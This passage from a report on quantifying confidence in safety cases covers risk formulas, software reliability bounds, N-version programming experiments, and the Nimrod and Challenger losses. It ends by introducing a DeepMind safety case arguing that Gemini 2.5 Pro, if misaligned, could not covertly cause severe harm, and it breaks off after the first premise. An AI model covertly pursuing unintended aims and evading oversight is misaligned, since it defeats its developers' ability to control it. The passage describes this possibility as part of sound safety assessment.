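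These interviews are better evidence of what people use than of what works. At least twelve of the thirteen critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks, and Diemert had helped develop incremental assurance, which relies on defeaters, so people who use defeaters may be overrepresented. Still, one participant reported that after the company began raising doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, roughly half of which were hard to fix. The same participant was the only one who spoke well of quantitative methods, and found that experts could give useful estimates for a Bayesian network.

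Avoiding numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. A number might have exposed the misunderstanding. But numbers can also lead people to discount a warning. They also describe how, before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers worried about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small.

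### Testing the figures

In their 2016 review, Graydon and Holloway suggested three ways to test whether a method measures confidence. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. It should give similar results for different but equally acceptable arguments about the same system. And systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. A method that always gave the result "medium" would pass the first test but be useless.

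Only two of the twelve methods in the review came with any data from users. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate some simple arguments. On average, the method's answers differed from a student's by about one step on the rating scale, roughly the same as the difference between a student's own two ratings of the same argument. But Cyra and Górski had adjusted the method to fit these students' answers, so close agreement was to be expected. Nair and colleagues showed their method to 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

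Bloomfield and Rushby support their new rules with derivations and worked examples, but do not compare the results with accident records. Barrett and colleagues compared probabilities with real outcomes, but only for general forecasting questions. This comparison is much harder for safety cases, because accidents are rare and most cases are confidential. A regulator with access to many cases could begin with more common events, for example by counting how often assessors later had to withdraw a subclaim they had rated at 95%.

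## What does confidence in the case imply about the chance of harm?

Suppose the pump's assessors are 99% confident in an argument that it gives a wrong dose at most once in a million infusions, and that their figure is well founded. The remaining 1% is the chance that the argument is wrong, not the chance of harm. The pump may still give the next patient the right dose if the argument is wrong, and it could harm someone even if the argument is right, because the claim allows one wrong dose in a million. To estimate the risk, we also need to know how dangerous the pump would be if the argument were right and if it were wrong.

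### Adding up the risk

The rules of probability link the two:

total risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the risk per infusion is one in a million if the argument is right and one in a hundred if it is wrong. The total is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the risk in the claim, but only a hundredth of the assessors' 1% doubt. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the maker redesigned the pump so that the claimed risk fell to one in a billion, the total would hardly change. If it halved the doubt, for instance by testing an assumption, the total would fall by almost half.

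The total is an average over the case where the argument is right and the case where it is wrong. A hospital that gives 10,000 infusions should expect about one wrong dose on average, but it will probably see none if the argument is right and about a hundred if it is wrong. A random fault affects one patient at a time, whereas a mistake in the argument can affect every pump the maker has sold.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong, because nobody knows what the mistake would be. If that risk were one in ten thousand, the total risk would be only about two in a million. If the pump were certain to fail when the argument is wrong, the total risk would be just over 1%. So the total risk is at most roughly equal to the assessors' doubt, and it may be far lower.

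### One in a billion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to possible global catastrophes. They imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so they suppose it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

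Their figure for flawed arguments is not especially pessimistic. Researchers who studied retractions in biomedicine estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know lives are at stake.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's theory, model and calculations, and an argument is right only if all three are free of them. Lord Kelvin's theory led him to greatly underestimate the age of the Earth because it left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial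 units and another expected metric ones.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. An influential analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

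The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. As Ord and colleagues say, experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument. But the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true. Even if an argument is wrong, the risk may be tiny, although it takes another argument to show this.

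Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss to assess the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this figure was too low to assume without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem about a physicist's remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10^-40. When an estimate is that small, almost all the risk comes from the chance that it is wrong.

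Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt about the argument behind it gives more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it. They agree that we can never rule out every mistake, but point out that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way: tiny black holes would evaporate; if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

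Some critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone blocks any action by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. The formula becomes arbitrary when there is no evidence about how large the risk would be if the argument were wrong. A regulator of infusion pumps has some evidence, because records of earlier pumps show how they failed and how often.

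Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that their own method is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and that the report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

### The worst case

An assessor who can't estimate the risk if the argument is wrong can assume the worst. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derive a bound from only a claim and an assessor's confidence in it. They had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where software shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the assessors reviewed the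 rest of the plant's safety case and found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Some assessors seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

To check this reasoning, let *p* be the unknown probability that the software fails on a demand. The assessor has a doubt of *x* about the claim that *p* is at most *y*.

1. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true. The worst possibility is that *p* is exactly *y*, which contributes (1 − *x*)*y* to the risk.
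2. With probability *x*, the claim is false. The worst possibility is that the software always fails, which contributes *x*.
3. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most (1 − *x*)*y* + *x*, or *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is the total-risk formula with the most pessimistic values for both risks, and it requires very high confidence. Suppose the assessors want to treat one in 1,000 as a safe figure because they have good evidence for one in 10,000. Then *x* can be at most 0.0009, so they must be at least 99.91% confident of the stricter claim. Even if the stricter claim were that the software never fails, they would need 99.9% confidence.

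Making the claim stricter does not help an assessor whose confidence stays at 99%. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and therefore feels sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. Under their bound, the engineer can conclude only that the chance of failure on a demand is at most about one in 100, which is ten times the rate the engineer felt sure of.

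Bishop and colleagues accept that the bound is too pessimistic to be useful by itself. Few people think that a pump that misses its safety target must fail every time. But without the bound, the assessors at Sizewell had no clear way to deal with their remaining doubt.

### Ruling out the worst case

A single successful use proves that the system does not always fail. The worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs then becomes less bad. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much less for an assessor who starts out 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, or 0.05% of the time. They also consider an assessor with the same confidence in that claim who thinks it 90% likely that the system has no faults at all. The table shows the highest chance of failure on the next demand that fits each assessor's beliefs:

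| Demands so far, all successful | No view about faults | 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.003% |

After 50 successes, a system that fails half the time is no longer a serious possibility, because it would almost certainly have failed by now. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands could easily have passed, but it would add little to the risk. The most worrying possibility is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, because it would have had a fair chance of passing and is still dangerous.

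The first assessor's bound can never fall below 0.05%, however many successes there are, because this assessor has said only that the failure rate is probably at most 0.05%. In the worst case, it is exactly 0.05%. The second assessor's bound keeps falling, because each success also makes it more likely that the system has no faults.

These results assume that the tests resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. At Sizewell B, engineers ran extensive realistic tests after the reactor received its licence, and these supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence.

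### Confidence that there are no faults

A claim that a system has no faults has another advantage. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, define a fault as a design flaw that could make the software violate its safety requirements in the intended use. Software without such faults never fails in that way, however long people use it. If *f* is the chance of failure per use when there are faults, and uses are independent, then

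P(no failure in *n* uses) = P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − *f*)^*n*

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. An assessor who is 90% confident that the pump's software has no faults can therefore be at least 90% confident that it will never cause a dangerous failure, however many times hospitals use it. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that, without this reasoning, an assessor would have to show that the software fails at most about once in 100,000 demands to be 90% sure of no failures in 10,000 demands.

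A case that leaves a 10% doubt about faults still supports a definite prediction about the system's whole life, and reducing the doubt to 5% improves that prediction. This is a good reason to grade confidence instead of only passing or failing a case. The prediction covers only design faults, however, so the assessor would have to deal separately with a battery that wears out.

Confidence that software has no faults can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Software without faults cannot fail, so the chance of failure on one demand is P(faults) × *f*, where *f* is the chance of failure if there are faults. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed there were faults, and so required enough testing to show that *f* was below one in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that there were none, showing that *f* was below one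 in 100 would have given the same overall figure with far fewer tests.

For aircraft, regulators seem to have assumed that any fault would cause a failure. To conclude that the risk was no more than one in a billion, assessors would then have to be 99.9999999% confident that there were no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "completely implausible". But the one-in-a-billion figure is only a guide to the underlying requirement, which is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in an aircraft type's service life. They suggest that 90% confidence in the absence of faults might be enough to meet that requirement.

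Being 90% confident that an aircraft has no dangerous faults would be a poor standard on its own. If regulators approved ten aircraft types at that level, they should expect one of them to have dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo add that if a faulty aircraft crashed on 1% of its flights, most people would find a 10% chance of faults unacceptable. The overall risk would then be one crash in 1,000 flights. Assessors therefore also need evidence that the aircraft would rarely fail even if it had faults.

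### What a good record adds

Successful operation can provide that evidence. To predict the future from it, an assessor normally has to say in advance how likely each possible failure rate is, which people find very hard. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this by assuming that, if there are faults, the failure rate has whatever value makes the prediction most pessimistic.

The most pessimistic failure rate for a faulty pump is between zero and 100%, as with the 50 successes. Assuming that a faulty pump always fails is less cautious than it may sound, because one successful infusion would then show that the pump has no faults. If the failure rate were close to zero, the pump would be nearly safe.

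Suppose a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without a failure and will drive as much again next year. If the assessor was 50% confident at the start that the system had no faults, the chance of another year without a failure is at least 83%. If the assessor was 90% confident, the chance is at least 97%. For the assessor who started at 90%, this minimum drops to about 93% over the next nine years, and it approaches 90% as the period gets longer.

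This affects aircraft because flight tests might include only 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make more than 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If there are no failures, those flights raise confidence in the next six months, and so on. They believe this explains why aircraft certification has worked so well. It does explain how regulators can reasonably approve each stage, but when the aircraft enters service, the worst-case chance that the type will never have a catastrophic failure is still only about 90%.

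One failure invalidates the argument, because the software must then have a fault. In Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case, the assessor must assume that the failure rate could be almost anything. They consider this a strength of the method because it matches what engineers usually do after a failure, which is to take the product out of service until they have corrected the fault, shown that the design was not to blame, or shown that failures will be rare enough.

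It is much less clear where the initial 90% should come from. A company might point to similar products that have worked for years, but nobody can be certain that those had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest replacing "no faults" with "so few failures that it makes no practical difference". Bloomfield and Rushby admit that conservative methods of combining confidence in the parts of a case may not easily reach 90%, and expect people to judge the case as a whole instead. The guarantee for the system's whole life would then depend on that judgement, without a formula to support it.

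### A simple backup

A probability of having no faults is also useful when a system has a backup. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, we can't multiply these figures to conclude that both fail together once in a million demands. Some demands are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that the main system's chance of failure can be multiplied by the chance that the backup has faults, if the backup is simple enough that it may have none. At Sizewell B, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the backup is hard-wired and does much less. Suppose a pump's main software fails to stop free flow on one in 1,000 demands, and assessors are 99% confident that a simple separate cut-off has no design faults. At worst,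 a faulty cut-off fails whenever the main software does, so the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

If we already know these two probabilities, learning that the main software failed on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the cut-off has a fault. But in practice assessors have to estimate the probabilities, and one mistake, such as engineers misunderstanding what the pump needs to do, could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability that a shared mistake defeats both parts, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. The pump's total would then be two in 100,000.

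In this calculation, an assessor's 1% doubt reduces the risk from the main software by a factor of 100. But once the shared mistake accounts for half the total risk, improving either part can at most halve that total. British assessors often refuse to accept any claimed risk below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby interpret this as recognition that some doubt about shared mistakes will always remain.

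### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Rushby think that realistic testing can support failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands. For much rarer failures, testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one fail, and one failure would be too little data for a reliable estimate.

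Studying how quickly a program improves as developers fix it can still leave them with an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli use data on a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as engineers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can shorten the test for systems that act rarely. If a system has to respond only once a day and engineers can test each response in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months. But flight controls respond ten or more times a second, so engineers can't speed up their test this way.

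Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about such extreme requirements. They found that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but is still not enough to show that a system meets these requirements.

More recent work shows that the amount of testing needed to support even a modest claim depends heavily on what assessors believe beforehand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare two assessors who want to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. The first initially treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and needs 4,602 successful tests. The second agrees about how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of three broad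 ranges, but assumes the worst about where it lies within them, and needs 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

Both assessors start with very little trust in the software, because treating every failure rate as equally likely implies a 99.99% chance that the rate is above one in 10,000 demands. An assessor with good evidence about how the developers built the software could reasonably start with more confidence and ask for fewer tests. But Salako and Muhammad warn that for extremely rare failures, these initial beliefs strongly affect the result, so assessors have to justify them.

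Checking such beliefs against experience is difficult because software for critical systems should have no faults left to find. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that researchers therefore can't judge a safety standard by counting the faults or failures it prevents. They propose an experiment to test whether confidence that software has no faults predicts that it will run without failures.

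## When does a good grade mislead a deployment decision?

A hospital may make a bad decision by relying on assessors' 99% confidence in a pump's safety case, even if that confidence is justified. The hospital also needs to know how much harm the pump could do if the case is wrong, how many patients it will treat, and whether the pump it is buying is still the one the assessors studied.

### A few doubts with most of the risk

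Suppose the pump's ten failure possibilities would together harm 100 patients per million infusions if the maker did nothing about them. Double-struck keys would cause 70 of these injuries, interference 20, and the other eight possibilities 10 in total. If the maker rules out those eight, it gets a count of 8|10 but removes only a tenth of the risk. Ruling out only double-struck keys and interference would give a count of 2|10 but remove nine-tenths of the risk.

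This pattern may be common. Developers can quickly resolve doubts about hazards they understand well, so the doubts that remain near the end are likely to be the difficult ones. Developers may also spread their effort too evenly. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complains that British military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

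A count is still a fair guide if the possibilities carry similar risks. If they don't, the maker can report the share of the risk it has removed, provided it has accident records or other evidence of how much risk each possibility carries.

### Evidence that fails together

N-version programming applies the idea of diverse evidence to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If three versions fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, at least two will fail on the same use about three times in a million.

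Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program to avoid filtering the same faults out of all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

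Most of the programs did very well. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs never failed together, but others did so far more often than independent programs would. For example, one Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Independent programs with these failure rates would fail together about once in 3.3 million cases, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that the Virginia program got wrong. An assessor who multiplied the two rates would have underestimated the chance of a joint failure by a factor of about 1,000.

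About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but not with the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. They do not blame the specification, which they had improved after problems in an earlier experiment.

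The experiment has limits. The longest program had only 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not apply to other software, and they do not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accuse them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures for software that hardly ever fails.

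The question has become more practical now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes people experimenting with many implementations of one specification. If one model writes them all, they may well repeat the same misinterpretations of the specification.

Different pieces of evidence in a safety case can share the same flaw. Suppose the pump's specification omits what should happen when the battery and the mains supply fail together. The testers and the engineers doing static analysis both work from that specification, so neither group will notice the omission, and 99.5% confidence from combining their results would be too high. Two kinds of evidence would still help catch other mistakes. In the experiment, the Virginia program was right in 613 of the 936 cases that the Irvine program got wrong. A combined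 grade is therefore informative if the assessors have looked for shared causes of error, or if they give little credit for independence they cannot demonstrate.

### Someone looking for the flaw

Test results usually support a claim about inputs that arise by chance or in ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a pump accepts 32-bit commands over the hospital network, and exactly one of the 4.3 billion possible commands opens the valve fully. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of including that command, and random interference would almost never produce it. An attacker who has studied the software could send it on the first attempt. Even an attacker who had to guess would find it in 25 days on average by sending 1,000 commands a second.

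The rate of one in 4.3 billion may therefore be accurate for accidents, but it is little help in estimating the chance of an attack. That chance depends on whether anyone wants to harm patients, whether they can reach the network, and how hard the command is to find. Counting closed doubts has the same weakness. If ten flaws were equally likely to cause accidents, fixing nine would prevent 90% of the accidents, but an attacker could still exploit the tenth.

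Attackers are less of a problem for confidence that a flaw does not exist. If assessors are 90% confident that no command can open the valve in this way, an attacker gives them no reason to lower that figure, because attackers can only exploit flaws that exist. But the assessors should no longer assume that the flaw, if it exists, will almost never matter. A grade can also be informative about attacks if it comes from testers who behaved like attackers, for example if they were skilled, had the source code for three months and could not open the valve.

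### One flaw in every copy

"A 1% chance of failure" could mean that one pump in a hundred has a bad battery, or that there is a 1% chance of a design flaw that will stop every pump. For a hospital network with 1,000 pumps, both give the same average number of failures:

| | Each pump has a separate 1% chance of failing | There is a 1% chance that all pumps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
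| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | Below one in ten million | 1% |

If batteries are the problem, 30 spare pumps will almost certainly be enough for the hospitals. If the design is flawed, spare pumps of the same design will fail too. The hospitals could buy some pumps from another maker, though the 1986 experiment suggests that the two designs may share flaws.

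The two kinds of doubt also call for different tests. Testing 100 batteries gives a much better estimate of the failure rate than testing one. But if a design flaw stops every pump whenever two particular alarms sound together, testing one pump with both alarms sounding is enough to reveal it, and repeating that test on another 99 adds nothing. So "99% confidence" is more useful to a buyer if the assessors explain whether the remaining 1% of doubt is about individual pumps or the whole design.

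### More use than the assessors expected

If a pump has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a wrong dose each time, a trial of 100 infusions has about a 1% chance of producing a wrong dose. If hospitals then use the pump for 10,000 infusions, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

After 100,000 infusions, a wrong dose is almost certain. The pump is no worse than it was during the trial, and the assessors' figure for each infusion may have been exactly right.

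In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, the median of the 27 programs, ranked by number of failures, failed 97 times in a million tests, or about once in 10,000. Such a program has a 98% chance of passing a 200-case acceptance test. Knight and Leveson suppose that a real radar system might meet an unusual event, like those in their tests, every ten minutes. At that rate, the program would face 200 such events in about 33 hours and 10,000 in about ten weeks, so it would fail about once every ten weeks on average.

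The 63% figure depends on uses failing independently. If there is instead a one-in-10,000 chance that the design is flawed and will fail on every use, the chance of any failure stays at one in 10,000 however often people use the pump. If failures come in clusters, for example on a ward near a transmitter, the chance of no failures is higher, but several patients may be hurt at once. A failure rate per use is still a good basis for a decision if the regulator approves a stated number of uses and reviews the case before allowing more.

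### A safety case for a different aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the causes, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and run back to a hot-air pipe, the cross-feed duct, which ignited it (executive summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

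The danger had built up through changes to the aircraft. Its manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. These were design flaws, so the whole Nimrod MR2 fleet was at risk.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists ways in which the Nimrod safety case, which engineers wrote between 2001 and 2005, did not match the aircraft that crews were flying. According to the safety case, a duct was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight to supply extra air-conditioning. The safety case also relied on a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist in that part of the aircraft, and on insulation that had gaps. Its writers estimated that fuel couplings would leak once per million flying hours. That would have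 meant one leak every 50 years even if the fleet had flown 20,000 hours a year, but in 1988 there had been about 30 a year.

The aircraft were also flying more than planned. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand while budgets and staff shrank. The Ministry of Defence had intended to retire the MR2 in 2006, but delays to its replacement kept it in service. Haddon-Cave thinks XV230 would probably not have been flying that September without those delays.

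Many other major accidents have followed a change in a system or in how people operate it, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Safety cases go out of date especially easily because people can modify a machine without anyone reviewing the argument. A grade remains informative after a change if the assessors have recorded the conditions it depends on and somebody keeps checking them. Any Nimrod crew member could have corrected the claim about the duct, but Haddon-Cave found that very few people at the aircraft's base knew the safety case existed.

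### "Open" and "Unclassified"

The Nimrod safety case was also unfinished. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its part, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the cross-feed duct.

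Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated one of them, H73, "Tolerable". In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

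A simple count of open hazards would have helped here, because nobody who saw that 40% were open could reasonably have thought that the work was complete. But if BAE Systems had closed 95% of the hazards and left H73 open, the aircraft would have been just as likely to catch fire. The project team also needed a list of the open hazards, with the worst possible outcome of each and the work still to do.

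### A number against a worry

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven people on board, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' concerns about how the seals would perform in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby say those estimates understated epistemic uncertainty and ignored the probability of a catastrophic failure.

An invented example shows how much such a concern can matter. Suppose managers estimate the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 10,000, assuming that the seals work normally. Engineers think there is a 5% chance that cold will make the seals fail to work normally and, if it does, a one-in-five chance of losing the shuttle. The total-risk formula then gives a risk of about 1%, a hundred times the managers' estimate. Even if the engineers' figures are only rough guesses, the managers could reasonably leave out the engineers' estimate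 only if they thought it was at least a hundred times too high.

People can also dismiss a warning because it comes without numbers. In 1998, a team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet warned that staff shortages and growing demands threatened safety. According to notes of a meeting that September to discuss the report, its warnings were "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the warnings had proved "very prescient".

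Graydon and Holloway worry that rigorous-looking calculations may lead decision-makers to trust "superficially plausible nonsense", a phrase they borrow from earlier critics. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that careless use of numbers can suppress judgement, but think careful use can sharpen it. One sensible precaution is to ask engineers who disagree with an estimate which of its assumptions they doubt, and to recalculate the risk as if those doubts were correct. If the new result would change the decision, the managers need to settle the disagreement before they use the estimate.

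### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later became a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems she sees in them. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. Regulators may make the same mistake. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarises her concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

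Haddon-Cave calls military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers argue that equipment is safe without examining why it might not be. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *Probative Blindness* describes how an organisation can put great effort into safety work while its beliefs about safety become less accurate.

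The bias can make weak evidence look strong even if every result in the file is genuine. Suppose each analysis of a safe pump has a 95% chance of a favourable result, and each analysis of an unsafe pump has a 50% chance. Suppose also that the results are independent and that an assessor starts out 50% confident that the pump is safe.

- If the maker plans ten analyses and all ten are favourable, the likelihood ratio is about 600, and the assessor should become 99.8% confident.
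- If the maker runs twenty analyses and puts ten favourable ones in the file, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, because an unsafe pump would produce at least ten favourable results 59% of the time. The assessor should be only about 63% confident.

The two files could look identical, so an assessor who doesn't know how the maker chose the results cannot tell which level of confidence is right.

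Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also note that people could ask the same questions of any safety activity.

Others doubt that the bias affects assessors much. In the 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin asks why, if it is such a big problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to the same mailing list, who had taught logic for decades, reports in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* seeing little sign of the bias in students once they had learned to assess arguments. The contributor also knew six to twelve professional assessors, and saw no difference between how they worked with safety cases and how people assess civil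 aircraft.

This evidence is anecdotal, and it mostly concerns how well people judge an argument they are shown. The evidence in that argument is selected earlier, and even a perfectly logical assessor cannot take ten bad results into account without knowing they exist.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "risk cases", write them in-house and give the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role. The Military Aviation Authority's manual cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who says the system depends on having someone with the skills to challenge each case.

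Assessors can also ask developers to list their planned analyses in advance and report every result. If the maker in the example had done this, the assessor would have seen ten unfavourable results as well as the ten favourable ones. A safe pump would almost never do so badly, so the assessor would have been nearly certain that the pump was unsafe.

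## How have graded safety arguments for AI models held up?

Assessors often can't see the results that a developer left out, but they can look for flaws in the argument it submits. A few AI developers have published their safety arguments, and outsiders have published criticisms of them, so we can see what some of the grades were based on and sometimes what happened afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

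In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Six outsiders reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that the model had good aims. They argued that even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developers did not intend, it could not cause severe harm by pursuing them covertly. The argument has two premises:

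1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
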